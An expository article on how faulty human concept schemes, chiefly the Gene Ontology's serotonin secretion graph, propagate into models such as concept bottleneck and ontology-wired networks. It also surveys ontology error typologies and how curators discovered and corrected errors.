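# What happens when the human concept scheme built into a model turns out wrong

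## What does it mean to build human concepts into a model?

A concept scheme is the set of concepts, definitions and relations that people specify for a model to use. A model here is a program that learns from examples, usually a neural network. A neural network consists of layers of simple computing units joined by connections whose strengths, or weights, change during training. Such a network can learn to diagnose disease from x-rays without using human concepts as an intermediate step. People still supply concepts so that they can follow the model's reasoning in familiar words, correct it, give it knowledge that a small data set lacks, or state what it should achieve. In biology and medicine, the concepts often come from a curated ontology, a published catalogue that editors maintain and that gives each concept an identifier, a definition and stated relations.

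Editors revise these catalogues because parts prove incomplete or mistaken. A model built on an earlier version keeps that version's errors until someone rebuilds or retrains it.

### One term and its correction

The Gene Ontology, which dates from 1999, is a curated set of concepts, and relations between them, for describing what genes do in any organism. Biologists call the concepts terms, and "serotonin secretion" is one. The January 2015 version had 40,810 terms and 78,078 relations (Tomczak, Mortensen and colleagues, 2018, *Interpretation of biological experiments changes with evolution of the Gene Ontology*).

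Serotonin is best known as a neurotransmitter, a substance that one nerve cell uses to signal another. According to *How the gene ontology evolves* (Leonelli et al., 2011), the curators who added the term "serotonin secretion" considered only this role and serotonin's role as a hormone, so they placed it under two broader terms, "hormone secretion" and "neurotransmitter secretion". Mast cells, which belong to the immune system, also release serotonin during allergic inflammation. When the curators added a narrower term, "serotonin secretion during acute inflammatory response", beneath "serotonin secretion", the graph implied that this inflammatory release was a kind of neurotransmitter secretion. That is false, because in inflammation serotonin acts on cells other than neurons. The curators removed the faulty placement and created another term, "serotonin secretion, neurotransmission", for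 the release that carries nerve signals.

In an earlier account, *Gene Ontology annotations*, Hill, Smith and colleagues (2008) instead credit the correction to a paper showing that immune cells secrete serotonin. A curator was entering the paper into a database at the time. Both accounts may be right, because curators regularly ask for a new term when no existing one fits a finding.

The case shows most of the parts of a curated ontology. Every term has a written definition and an identifier, such as GO:0001820 for "serotonin secretion". The entry *serotonin secretion* in ZFIN, a zebrafish database that reproduces the ontology, defines the term as "the regulated release of serotonin by a cell" and lists neurons, gut cells and some immune cells as makers of serotonin. A term's name can change while its identifier stays the same. The inflammation term now appears in ZFIN as "serotonin secretion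 involved in inflammatory response", apparently the same concept, with the "acute" wording kept as a synonym. According to the Gene Ontology's overview, old identifiers remain on record even when editors merge two terms or withdraw one.

Relations join the terms into a graph, in which a term may have several parents. Two relations matter most:

- *A is_a B* means that A is a subtype of B, so that every case of A is a case of B.
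- *A part_of B* means that A, wherever it exists, exists as part of B. The reverse need not hold: B can occur without A.

Both relations occur close to the serotonin case. Planteome, a plant-biology database with its own copy of the ontology, lists *serotonin secretion by mast cell* as is_a "serotonin secretion involved in inflammatory response" and part_of "mast cell degranulation", the process in which a mast cell empties its stores.

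An annotation is a recorded link between a thing and a concept. In the Gene Ontology, the thing is a gene product, usually a protein, and the record also cites a source and the type of evidence. Curators need not repeat the record for broader terms because, as the Gene Ontology's *Introduction to GO annotations* explains, a link to one term implies a link to all the broader terms above it along is_a and part_of. This works for is_a because if every A is a B, whatever takes part in A takes part in B. It works for part_of because, for example, a protein in the inner membrane of a mitochondrion is in a mitochondrion. Other relations do not allow this inference. The Gene Ontology's guide to relations gives the example of a protein involved in regulating glycolysis, the breakdown of sugar, which need not take part in glycolysis itself. Negative records carry over to narrower terms instead, so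 a protein without kinase activity also lacks every narrower kind of kinase activity, but a missing record implies nothing.

Upward inheritance saves curators much work, but it requires every is_a link to hold in every case. Suppose a curator reads a sound paper on mast cells and correctly links a protein to serotonin release in inflammation. Under the old graph, that record would also have implied that the protein takes part in neurotransmitter secretion. Nobody would have written that false statement, and rechecking the paper would not have revealed it, because it follows from a true record and a false link in the graph.

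The repair kept the inference where it was valid. In the copy of the ontology at Virtual Fly Brain, a fruit-fly database, the term for neurotransmission has both "serotonin secretion" and "neurotransmitter secretion" as parents. Planteome's list of relations shows that the link to "hormone secretion" has since been removed too.

| Term | Parents before the correction | Parents in later versions |
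|---|---|---|
| serotonin secretion | hormone secretion; neurotransmitter secretion | signal release; serotonin transport |
| serotonin secretion in inflammation | serotonin secretion | serotonin secretion |
| serotonin secretion, neurotransmission | (no such term) | serotonin secretion; neurotransmitter secretion |

### Four places where a scheme can enter

A scheme like this can reach a model through its training data, where concepts serve as labels to predict or as input features. The *DeepPheno* network predicts which traits result when a gene stops working, using around 4,000 ontology classes, and forces its predictions to agree with the ontology's hierarchy. If a classifier designed this way had used the old serotonin graph, a high score for "serotonin secretion" would have forced a score at least as high for "neurotransmitter secretion".

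Designers can also require the model to predict the concepts first and then compute its answer from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) presents a knee x-ray model in which one layer must score ten clinical features, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The rest of the network then grades the severity of arthritis from those ten scores alone.

In other networks the scheme determines the wiring. Each unit stands for a term. *Strategies to include prior knowledge in omics analysis with deep neural networks* describes the rule that training may adjust the weight between two units only if one term is a child of the other, while all other weights stay at zero. DCell, an early network of this type, uses yeast cells' genes to predict how fast the cells grow, and its units correspond to parts of the Gene Ontology. A network wired this way from the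 old graph would have had a connection from "serotonin secretion" up to "neurotransmitter secretion".

Training can shrink the weight on a false link towards zero if the data support it, but it cannot add a link that the designers left out. The choice of ontology therefore matters. *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration* (Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 86 papers on such networks and found surprisingly little study of how that choice affects results, although one of the papers reported that performance differed with the ontology. The design remains in use. *Biology‐informed neural networks learn nonlinear representations from omics data* (August 2026) applies it to genomic prediction.

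Finally, people may write a system's goal in a scheme's terms. For example, a laboratory system's goal might be to find drugs that reduce neurotransmitter secretion, where the system counts everything the Gene Ontology places under that term. Under the ontology's old graph, a drug that only stopped mast cells from releasing serotonin would have counted as a success.

The laboratory system is hypothetical, but ontologies already shape what models learn to optimise. *Semantic similarity and machine learning with ontologies* describes methods of predicting gene function in which the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) depends on how similar two answers are as parts of a larger structure, such as a tree or graph. A goal in the fuller sense also governs what a system does after training. Agent theorists call it an ontological crisis when a system comes to represent the world in new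 terms while its goal still uses the old ones.

### The concept bottleneck model

Of these designs, the required layer of concepts has the simplest mathematics and the most direct experiments. A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, *g*, takes an input *x*, such as an image, and produces a list of concept scores, ĉ = *g*(*x*). The second, *f*, computes the answer from those scores, ŷ = *f*(ĉ). Nothing else about the image is supposed to reach *f*. Training requires examples in which people have supplied both the right answer *y* and the right value *c* of every concept, and in the joint form of training it reduces the sum over all examples of

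L_Y(*f*(*g*(*x*)), *y*) + λ · Σⱼ L_C(*g*ⱼ(*x*), *c*ⱼ)

The L_Y term is the task loss, the error in the final answer. The L_C term is the concept loss, the error in each concept score *j*, summed over all concepts. λ sets the weight of the concept loss. When λ = 0, the human concepts do not affect training, and the model is an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also trained the two parts separately. In the independent version, *f* learns from the concept values that people supplied, while in the sequential version it learns from the scores that an already trained *g* produces. In joint training, unlike in these two versions, the task loss can change the concept scores, so a score may come to carry information that its concept does not. Researchers call this leakage.

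They tested these models on 36,369 knee x-ray records and on 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The bird concepts were 112 attributes such as wing colour. On knees, the joint model was slightly more accurate than an ordinary network, with a typical error of 0.418 against 0.441 on a four-level severity scale. On birds, it misidentified 19.9 percent of the photographs, against 17.5 percent for the ordinary network and 24.0 percent for the independent version. A model can therefore include a layer of human concepts without losing much accuracy.

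The tests favoured the human concepts, however. Radiologists use the ten knee features to assign the severity grade, so the features left out little that was needed to predict it. The bird attributes were noisy, and the researchers cleaned them by majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crows in the data had black wings, every crow was labelled as having black wings. This is a reasonable way to remove careless labelling, but it also mislabels any crow whose wings really are pale.

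The layer's main attraction is that people can intervene on it. In an intervention, someone sets a concept's value by hand inside the running model, and *f* then recomputes the answer. If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is only an image artifact, she can set that score to "absent" and get a new grade. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points out that the radiologist can also use an intervention as a hint, by telling the model about a bone spur before it has processed the image.

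An intervention changes a number in the model without changing anything in the patient. The concept doesn't have to cause the outcome for the intervention to help. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling, which does not cause osteoarthritis. Correcting the swelling score can still improve the predicted grade because the two are correlated. But the intervention does need a path from the concept to the answer. If a network predicts the concepts and the answer as separate outputs, changing a concept does not change the answer. If the network has a side channel, which lets information outside the human-specified concepts reach the answer, the intervention has an effect, but the rest of the image still influences the result.

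### Misreadings, false records and wrong concepts

The radiologist's correction works because "bone spur" is a good concept and the model gave it the wrong score for this image. Better images or more training might have prevented the mistake, and correcting that one score fixes it.

A factual error differs from an error in the concept scheme because it can be corrected without changing the concepts. Hill and colleagues report that curators linked the mouse gene *Shh* to the term "heart development" because mice without working copies of the gene grew defective hearts. If later experiments traced the defect to some other cause, curators would amend the record but would have no reason to change the term or its meaning.

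In the serotonin case, the concepts themselves were at fault. The mast-cell finding was correct and was recorded correctly, but the database still implied something false. The same can happen in a model. Espinosa Zarlenga gives the example of a network that has to recognise reptiles but whose concepts do not include "scales". It may score every concept on its list correctly and still go wrong, and a user who knows that the animal has scales has no score to set. From here on, "mismatch" means only this kind of gap between a concept scheme and what it is meant to describe. The term does not cover a misread x-ray or a false record, however harmful.

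In practice the three can be hard to tell apart, because each may first appear as a surprising answer or a contradiction. A curator who read the mast-cell paper could have concluded that the experiment was faulty. The milder diagnoses are also easier to record with the available forms of correction. When published experiments conflict, the Gene Ontology lets curators record both that a protein has a function and that it does not. But they cannot use an annotation to object that a term is in the wrong place, so somebody has to take that objection to the editors. A bottleneck model is even more limited. Its score for "bone spur" can be high, low or in between, but no score can indicate that "bone spur" lumps together two conditions that a doctor ought to treat differently.

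## In what ways can a concept scheme be wrong?

The old serotonin graph contained a false link, which editors can fix by deleting it, while the reptile classifier lacked a concept it needed, which they can add. Werner Ceusters and Barry Smith, who build and criticise medical ontologies, worked out a fuller list of such faults in *A Realism-Based Approach to the Evolution of Biomedical Ontologies* (2006). They wanted to measure whether each new version of an ontology improved on the one before, so they asked the same questions about every term.

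They call their approach realist. In their view a term should stand for something in the world, such as a kind of tumour, and not for an idea in an expert's mind. They ask:

- Does the thing exist?
- If it does, is it relevant to the ontology's purpose?
- Do the ontology's authors believe that it exists, and do they think it relevant?
- Does the term, as someone entered it, refer to what the authors meant?

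Finally, a concept scheme can be wrong because of a slip. An editor who means the ileum, a part of the gut, may type "ilieum", which names nothing, or "ilium", which names a hip bone.

The answers yield 15 cases. Nine are about terms that are present. Authors include a term only if they believe that the thing exists and matters, so these nine differ in what is true of the thing and in how the entry turned out. The other six are about absent terms. Authors may leave a thing out because they think it irrelevant or because they do not believe in it, and either judgement may be right or wrong. Each case has an error count:

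| The thing is | Present, entered as intended | Present, slip: names nothing | Present, slip: names something else | Absent, thought irrelevant | Absent, thought not to exist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| real and relevant | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| real but irrelevant | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| not real | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Every number matches a simple count of errors. A wrong belief about existence, a wrong belief about relevance, keeping a term when there is nothing for it to name, and a slip each count as one error. A slip that makes the term name the wrong thing counts as two.

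The tally counts mistaken judgements without weighting them by harm. Leaving a real disease out of a diagnostic ontology counts as one error. So does wrongly believing that a disease exists but leaving it out as irrelevant, although Ceusters and Smith themselves regard that mistake as harmless.

### One term over three versions

An ontology's authors cannot know how many errors it contains, since they would fix any they knew of. They can only revise their opinion of earlier versions, and Ceusters and Smith follow one term through two such revisions. Their example is abstract, so suppose that the ontology serves heart surgeons and that its authors want the term to name a small ligament in the knee. The ligament is real but irrelevant to heart surgery, and a typo has left the term naming nothing. The term therefore has two errors, but the authors believe it has none.

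In version 2, the authors correct the slip. They still think the ligament is relevant, so they now believe that version 1 contained one error and that they have gained one point. Later they decide that no such ligament exists, and they delete the term from version 3. If they are right, version 2 contained a correctly typed term for something that doesn't exist, which counts as three errors. Version 1 also had the slip, so it had four errors. Version 3 therefore appears to gain three points over version 2 and four over version 1.

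| Judged | Errors in version 1 | Errors in version 2 | Errors in version 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| by the authors at version 1 | 0 | | |
| by the authors at version 2 | 1 | 0 | |
| by the authors at version 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| by the facts | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The bottom row follows from Ceusters and Smith's rules. Correcting the slip was a real gain of one point. The deletion removed an irrelevant term, but it came from a new false belief that the ligament does not exist, so the count stayed at one. The people who made the changes think they gained four points when they gained one.

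*Applying the Realism-Based Ontology-Versioning Method for Tracking Changes* (Seppälä, Smith and Ceusters, 2014) scored three versions of the Basic Formal Ontology, a small set of very general categories, such as "process", that many biomedical ontologies build on. The method treats the newest version as correct and gives it the top score of 1. The first version scored 1 while it was the only one, 0.92 after the second came out, and 0.62 after the third, although its text had not changed.

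The size of the fall depended on the assumption that whatever is relevant now was always relevant. Seppälä and colleagues report that both older versions would have scored above 0.9 if they had let relevance vary from version to version with the authors' opinion. Such a score measures how far the authors have changed their minds, which is progress only if the newest version is the best one.

### Four reasons for a change

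Change logs usually record that editors added, deleted, merged or split a term. Ceusters and Smith mention one system that distinguishes 27 sorts of change but has no place to record why anyone made them. They separate four reasons:

- The world changed, as when a new pathogen evolves.
- Understanding changed. Mast cells released serotonin long before the Gene Ontology's curators took account of it.
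- Editors reassessed what is relevant to the ontology's purpose.
- An editor had slipped, for example by entering one thing twice under two spellings.

The deletion may look the same in the log in all four cases, but it affects how we should read old records differently in each. If editors delete a strain of virus because it has died out, last year's diagnoses of it are still true, but if they delete it because it never existed, those diagnoses were false.

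An ontology can also become wrong because the world changes, even if nobody edits it. Suppose a catalogue lists the strains now in circulation, and its editors fail to notice that one has died out. The term for that strain was correct but now refers to nothing, and its error count has risen from zero to three.

Seppälä and colleagues found that the reasons for changes are hard to recover afterwards, even though Smith is one of the Basic Formal Ontology's authors. A conversion file matched both "processual entity" and "process" in the old version to "process" in the new one. The editors might have deleted the first term, merged the two, or renamed the first and dropped the second. People who knew the ontology said the last explanation was right. When asked about another term, "object boundary", the ontology's authors gave conflicting answers. Some reasons were more mundane than the typology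 suggests. Smith said that two terms for regions of space-time had been removed, at least for now, because they "cause too many problems for people".

### Six faults in plain terms

The original 15 cases did not cover ambiguous terms or duplicates, which are terms that name something another term already names. By 2014 Ceusters had added two cases for duplicates. Seppälä and colleagues then added five more, for terms that refer ambiguously to two things and for absent things that a scheme's authors had never considered and so could not have disbelieved in. Such omissions turned out to be common. The first Basic Formal Ontology lacked more than fifty terms and links that its authors had not considered, compared with 13 that they had thought irrelevant.

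The same study scored links between terms the same way it scored the terms themselves. A false is_a link is treated like a term for something unreal, because nothing in the world corresponds to it.

In plain terms, the cases come down to six faults:

| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| missing concept | no "scales" in a scheme for recognising reptiles |
| empty concept | "phlogiston", a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off |
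| one concept for two things | "diabetes", which covers diabetes mellitus and diabetes insipidus |
| two concepts for one thing | "phosphogluconate pathway" and "pentose phosphate cycle" |
| false relation | "serotonin secretion" as a kind of "neurotransmitter secretion" |
| irrelevant concept | a knee ligament in an ontology for heart surgeons |

Smith and Ceusters give the phlogiston and diabetes examples in *Ontological realism* (2010), a long defence of their method. They also mention the two pathway names as a case where ontologists have to ask biologists what each term refers to.

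A scheme is incomplete if it is missing a concept, and mistaken if it has an empty concept, one concept for two things, or a false relation. Irrelevant concepts mostly waste effort. Duplicates do more damage, because a search under one name misses the records filed under the other. A slip is a cause of these faults rather than a separate one. It may leave behind an empty concept or a duplicate, for instance.

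One error can fit several of these descriptions. The editors of the Gene Ontology repaired the serotonin graph by removing a false relation and adding a missing concept. But the old graph's placement of "serotonin secretion" could equally be described as conflating nerve signalling with inflammation.

### Does reality settle the matter?

Ceusters and Smith use reality as their benchmark, but they admit that only someone with a "god's eye perspective" could say what truly exists and is relevant. They therefore treat each new version of an ontology as containing a little of that perspective. But a new version can also be mistaken, as the knee ligament shows. They also suggest an outside check, arguing that if a program works better once its ontology includes some new thing, that thing, or something very like it, is more likely to exist.

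Merrill (2010) objected to the philosophy behind the method. Smith and Ceusters want terms to refer to universals, which are repeatable kinds that many individuals share, as all flu patients share influenza. Merrill agreed with many of their criticisms of older medical terminologies and saw promise in some of their proposals, but he argued that neither requires universals, since doctors can describe tests for flu and the conditions for diagnosing it without mentioning a flu universal. He concluded that scientists should ask which descriptions their theories need and keep the ones that survive testing. Smith and Ceusters replied that a test could not work on one patient after another unless there was something repeatable to detect.

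Merrill also thought that the doctrine could conflict with evidence. Smith and Ceusters hold that if a term names a universal, its bare negation does not name one. Studies might well show that non-smokers get less heart and lung disease, and Merrill inferred that a realist would have to reject that finding. Smith and Ceusters answered that "non-smoker" here means a human being who does not smoke, which an ontology can define from "human being" and "act of smoking". The bare negation would also include numbers and glasses of water. The answer works, but it means that a concept can be sound and useful without naming a universal of its own.

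In their other reply, they concede more by presenting realism as a working method. Developers assume that each term refers to something, knowing they may be wrong, and withdraw the term if science shows that they are. Someone who denies that universals exist can read talk of them as shorthand for scientists' beliefs or usage and still get the full practical benefit. If that is so, Merrill is right that the method does not need the metaphysics.

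A concept scheme can still be checked against a more modest benchmark, the facts about the things it describes. The facts about mast cells were enough to show that the old serotonin link was false, and a theory of universals adds nothing to that evidence.

Requiring a concept to refer to something real causes more trouble when nobody yet knows whether the thing exists. The Basic Formal Ontology requires every class to have real instances. Dumontier and Hoehndorf (2010), in *Realism for scientific ontologies*, objected that existence is hard to show, especially for things nobody can observe directly, such as elementary particles, and that scientists need to communicate their theories unambiguously in the meantime. In 2010 physicists were still looking for the Higgs boson, and they could hardly have planned the search without a term for it. If the test is whether a term helps scientists communicate,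 this one belonged in an ontology whether or not the particle existed.

Smith and Ceusters replied that the requirement applies only to reference ontologies, which cover settled science. Other ontologies can give a doubtful term a provisional identifier, much as chemists give an element a provisional name until a laboratory has verifiably made it. This division of labour is sensible, but it can leave reference ontologies incomplete. For example, physicists announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012. A reference ontology of particles that excluded it in 2010 avoided the risk of an empty concept, but under the 2006 typology it would have a missing concept.

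Schulz, Brochhausen and Hoehndorf offered a compromise the following year in *Higgs bosons, mars missions, and unicorn delusions*. They place a realist ontology inside a larger logical theory that allows classes with no members, so that hypotheses and unrealised plans can have terms too. In their slides for the same paper (2011), they contrast three attitudes. The realist rejects a class with no members, the logician accepts any class that obeys the syntax, and the user wants an identifier with a clear meaning for annotating what scientists write. "Unicorn" would fail the realist's standard but could pass the other two.

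### Wrong for which purpose?

Realism allows more than one correct scheme. Ceusters and Smith accept that people can correctly describe one thing both as brown and as reflecting light of a certain wavelength, or one event both as a purchase and as a sale. In *Review of What is an ontology?*, Osumi-Sutherland (2010) likewise holds that realism offers a way to judge an ontology's quality without implying that there is one true way to categorise an object.

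A false relation between concepts is a fault whatever the scheme is used for. So is an empty concept, one that refers to nothing, at least when someone uses it to describe the world. A historian of chemistry may need "phlogiston", but as the name of something chemists believed in.

Whether a concept is missing or irrelevant depends on purpose by definition. Whether it is wrong to use one concept for two things also depends on purpose, though less obviously. Diabetes mellitus and diabetes insipidus both cause thirst and heavy urination, so a ward that only needs to know which patients must have water within reach could use a single concept for both. That would be dangerous for a doctor prescribing insulin, which treats only diabetes mellitus. Anyone who objects that a concept lumps things together therefore needs to name a decision that requires telling them apart. Purpose also matters when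 two concepts seem to be duplicates. "Brown" and a wavelength may describe the same surface, but a decorator and a physicist have different uses for them.

Sometimes several schemes would serve the same purpose equally well. Smith and Ceusters recommend choosing one, arbitrarily if necessary, and promoting it vigorously, as a country settles on one side of the road for driving. One of their examples is the rule that every term in an ontology should be a singular noun or noun phrase. Neuhaus and Hastings (2022), in *Ontology Development is Consensus Creation, Not (Merely) Representation*, go further and treat creating agreement among people who disagree as a central part of building a shared ontology. A scheme that ignores the agreement may contain nothing false, but its records may not combine with other people's. If two hospitals divide the same disease into subtypes differently, both may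 keep accurate records and still be unable to add up their patients by subtype.

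## How did errors in biomedical ontologies come to light?

To find out how an ontology's errors come to its editors' attention, the philosopher of science Sabina Leonelli asked curators of the Gene Ontology by email for cases in which they had changed its biological content. In *How the gene ontology evolves*, she and four curators sort the cases by what prompted the change: an anomaly in the ontology, a widening of its scope, a word that research communities used differently, a discovery, or a need for new relations between terms.

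The curators volunteered cases that seemed typical, significant and easy to explain, so the collection cannot show how often each kind of change occurs. It also contains only faults that somebody noticed and repaired.

### Anomalies

Besides the serotonin graph, the curators describe an anomaly involving immunity. Early versions of the Gene Ontology treated "immune response" and "defense response" as synonyms. But the immune system also learns to tolerate harmless foreign substances, such as those in food, which is an immune response in which the body does not defend itself. At a meeting in November 2005, participants presented several cases that did not fit, and the editors separated the two terms. The terms still shared an ancestor, because each is a reaction to a stimulus, but they were no longer directly linked.

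Immunologists already knew about tolerance. The fault surfaced when people compared the ontology with particular cases, as it did with serotonin.

### New species and new fields

The Gene Ontology began as a joint project of databases for the fruit fly, the mouse and yeast. All three are eukaryotes, organisms whose cells have a nucleus and usually mitochondria. In eukaryotes, the enzyme complexes that carry out the tricarboxylic acid (Krebs) cycle, a series of reactions that releases energy from food, sit in the mitochondrial matrix, the innermost space of the mitochondrion. The ontology therefore listed "tricarboxylic acid cycle enzyme complex" as part_of "mitochondrial matrix".

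Bacteria have similar complexes but no mitochondria. Their complexes are in the cytosol, the fluid that fills the cell. When curators extended the ontology to bacteria, the old link would have placed bacterial proteins in mitochondria. So the curators added "mitochondrial" to the existing term's name and created two more terms, a general one under "cytoplasm" and one for complexes in the cytosol.

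Adding a new field exposed different faults. Until editors completed a revision in September 2006, the ontology's immune terms covered only higher vertebrates. Biologists who study plants and insects also speak of immune systems, but the terms for their organisms' responses, such as "melanization defense response" in insects, were elsewhere in the graph. No statement about these terms was false, but a search for everything under "immune response" would have missed them because the links were absent. The revision grouped them all under "immune response".

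Work on parasites showed that the ontology used the single term "cytolysis" both when a parasite bursts a cell and when the body's own immune system destroys one to stop an infection. In 2004 a consortium of researchers on plant-associated microbes began working with the editors, and they added about 450 terms for interactions between organisms. The editors also had to change the annotation format, which until then could not record both species in an interaction.

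### One word in two communities

When the ontology expanded to cover plants in 2001, the term "gametogenesis" immediately caused a problem. The curators had defined it as the "generation, maintenance, and proliferation of gametes", with animal eggs and sperm in mind. Plant biologists use the same word for the formation of a gametophyte, a stage of the plant's life cycle that has a single set of chromosomes and produces gametes.

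Both communities had the biology right, but if each had used the term in its own sense, a search for genes involved in gametogenesis would have returned genes for two different processes. The curators kept "gametogenesis" for the formation of gametes, defined a gamete as "a haploid reproductive cell" and dropped "proliferation". They gave plant biologists a new term, "gametophyte development".

### Discoveries

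For decades, biologists had seen the filaments of the cytoskeleton, a cell's internal framework, only in eukaryotes. The ontology's definition followed the textbooks and described the framework "of eukaryotic cells". Then evidence accumulated that bacteria have cytoskeletons too. A curator could not have used the term to record that finding under the old definition, so the ontology's editors deleted the word "eukaryotic".

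The conoid error was different, because the ontology had recorded a guess as a fact. The conoid is a small structure in a group of parasites that includes *Toxoplasma*. Electron microscopes showed that it consists of fibres. Most researchers supposed that these were microtubules, which are hollow rods built from the protein tubulin, so the ontology gave "conoid" an is_a link to "microtubule". Later work showed that the fibres are made mainly of tubulin, but that it is arranged very differently than in ordinary microtubules. The curators removed the is_a link and rewrote the definition.

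### Loose relations

The most far-reaching repairs redefined the relations between terms. Curators had used part_of without a strict definition. For example, the molecular complexes TRAMP and the exosome both had a part_of link to "nucleus", although TRAMP occurs only in the nucleus and the exosome also occurs in the cytoplasm. The editors restricted part_of to links that hold in every case and changed the graph to match.

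Even a strict definition of part_of did not prevent errors where curators had drawn the link in the wrong direction. Spliceosomes are the molecular machines that cut unneeded stretches out of the RNA copies of genes. Most eukaryotes have a major and a minor form. A smaller complex, U5 snRNP, occurs in both, so the ontology listed it as part_of each. Under the strict definition, this meant that every U5 snRNP, and so every gene product annotated to it, was part of a minor spliceosome. Baker's yeast has U5 snRNP but no minor spliceosome, so correct records about yeast genes implied that their products were in a complex yeast does not have.

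The curators reversed the relation and used *has_part*, where *A has_part B* means that every A contains some B. Every minor spliceosome contains a U5 snRNP, and yeast is not a counterexample because it has no minor spliceosomes. Annotations do not pass from a part to its whole along *has_part*, so the false conclusion about yeast no longer followed.

The ontology had also misused part_of by making every regulating process part_of the process it regulates, which is wrong in cases like the regulation of glycolysis. The editors introduced separate relations for regulation.

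A similar assumption remained in the Gene Ontology's link between the activity of DNA-binding transcription factors, proteins that switch genes on or off, and transcription, the copying of genes into RNA. Huntley and colleagues (2014) report in *Understanding how and why the Gene Ontology and its annotations evolve* that the editors removed the link in November 2011, having decided that proteins with this activity do not always take part directly in transcription. This also removed about 2,500 annotations that had been inferred from the link.

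### Why new users find old faults

Many of these faults came to light when people applied the ontology to a species or field its authors had not had in mind, or when an unexpected group of users took it up. For example, the link from Krebs cycle complexes to the mitochondrion holds in eukaryotes but not in every organism with a Krebs cycle, and no record could show this while every organism in the database had mitochondria. An assumption that holds for every case so far causes no errors, so nobody has a reason to write it down or question it.

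The pattern has exceptions. Curators corrected the conoid term because of better evidence about a familiar structure. The U5 snRNP link had a counterexample in yeast, which had been in the ontology from the start, but someone had to work out what the link implied about yeast. The Gene Ontology was also expanding quickly in these years, so curators had many such cases to remember when Leonelli wrote to them.

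Curators can look for this type of fault deliberately. In 2010 the Gene Ontology Consortium began adding rules that specify which organisms a term applies to, such as a rule that "flower development" applies only to flowering plants. The first check against these rules exposed about 1.6 million erroneous annotations, according to Huntley and colleagues.

That figure counts false records, and most of the scheme may have been sound. One batch of false records arose because an automatic pipeline linked a protein family found in both bacteria and eukaryotes to an enzyme complex specific to mitochondria. The ontology already had a broader term that suited both groups, and the pipeline's designers switched to it. But the rules also led editors to clarify some definitions. Fungi and mammals organise their microtubules from different structures, the spindle pole body and the centrosome, and the old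 definitions did not make clear which term applied to which organisms.

### What the curators contribute

Somebody must still decide whether a surprising case means the record or the concept is wrong. Leonelli and the curators argue that this takes a person who can read current experiments, judge how much weight specialists give them, and work out how a change would affect the surrounding terms. They say this is why even small revisions are slow.

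The editors call in outside specialists for larger revisions, as they did for heart development, kidney development and programmed cell death. The term "apoptotic process", for a form of programmed cell death, had gone through 54 edits by 2014. Most only added synonyms or made other simple changes, but some refined the definition as experiments clarified what the process includes. Annotation also reveals gaps. Curators who set out to record everything known about 88 human proteins of the peroxisome, a small cell compartment, found they needed 49 new terms.

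Language models can now do some of this work. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* (Aleksander, Balhoff and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which several curators evaluated term definitions written by a model. Some definitions were plausible but subtly wrong, and only the more expert curators noticed. The Consortium has since deployed an agent, built on stronger models, that researches and drafts terms and checks its changes with validation software. The Consortium was still evaluating the agent in late 2025.

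Such software can catch a formal contradiction, but the conoid's old classification under "microtubule" contradicted nothing else in the ontology. A reviewer would have needed to know the research on the parasite to notice the error.

### From growth to pruning

Tomczak and colleagues found that the Gene Ontology grew from 16,139 terms and 21,998 relations in February 2004 to 40,810 terms and three and a half times as many relations in January 2015. Editors also revised existing content in that period, deleting 6,833 relations and mapping 2,356 terms to new ones.

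The ontology has since begun to shrink. It has three branches: molecular function (what a gene product does), biological process (the larger task it contributes to) and cellular component (where it acts). Aleksander and colleagues compared the release of July 2025 with that of November 2022:

| Branch | Terms in July 2025 | Added since November 2022 | Withdrawn since November 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
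| molecular function | 10,155 | 359 | 1,483 |
| cellular component | 4,052 | 103 | 90 |
| biological process | 25,699 | 306 | 2,600 |
| total | 39,906 | 768 | 4,173 |

In under three years, editors withdrew about a tenth of all terms, more than five for each one they added. For many years the ontology grew mainly because curators requested terms they needed to record particular findings. These requests have become rarer, and for about five years the editors have put more effort into reviewing whole branches from the top down.

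Not all of the 4,173 terms were withdrawn because they were false. Some were duplicates, such as "DNA methylation on cytosine", which was filed as a biological process but repeated what a term for an enzyme's activity already covered. Others described chemical reactions that do not occur in living cells under normal conditions, or the effect of disrupting a gene in an experiment rather than anything the gene normally does. Users had also complained that their analyses returned long lists of nearly identical terms. In Ceusters and Smith's classification, many of these changes would count as new judgements about relevance.

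Counting terms can also miss a major revision. In *Structural Changes in Gene Ontology Reveal Modular and Complex Representations* (2025), Valverde, Vidiella and colleagues reconstructed the network of is_a links in 40 versions of the Gene Ontology from 2009 to 2024. In late 2019, the cellular component branch kept 96 percent of its terms but lost about half of its is_a links.

The editors had removed broad terms such as "cell part", "membrane part" and "organelle part". These terms had let curators express location as if it were a subtype, so that anything in a membrane became a kind of "membrane part". In the new version, the editors stated location with part_of and separated anatomical structures from protein complexes. They wanted the branch to agree with a general ontology of anatomy and to support models of how gene products act on one another, and were not responding to a discovery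 about cells. They had doubted the old terms for years, and since 2012 had told curators not to annotate anything directly to "nuclear part", a term of the same type.

Valverde and colleagues conclude more broadly that the ontology's shape reflects its makers' habits as well as biology. A few terms have very many direct subtypes while most have few, and the same pattern appears in the class structure of large computer programs, where engineers keep extending the parts they already use. The resemblance is weak evidence because, as they acknowledge, many networks inside living cells also show this pattern. The 2019 change is better evidence, because half of a branch's is_a links disappeared when the editors changed their method, although the cells had not changed.

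### Bacteria reclassified by their genomes

New data upset a much larger share of another scheme, the classification of bacteria. Bacteria have few visible features to sort them by. *The dynamic history of prokaryotic phyla* (Pallen, 2024) recounts that Ferdinand Cohn divided them by shape in the 1870s, into spheres, rods, filaments and spirals. A century later, microbiologists defined some of the largest groups by the structure of the cell wall. Most species do not grow in a laboratory, so nobody knew they existed until recently.

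Researchers can now recover bacterial genomes directly from environmental samples such as soil or water. A team at the University of Queensland built an evolutionary tree from 120 genes that vary little across bacteria, and made it the basis of the Genome Taxonomy Database. They broke up groups whose members came from separate branches of the tree. They also adjusted the ranks, such as genus and family, so that each stood for a similar degree of evolutionary divergence.

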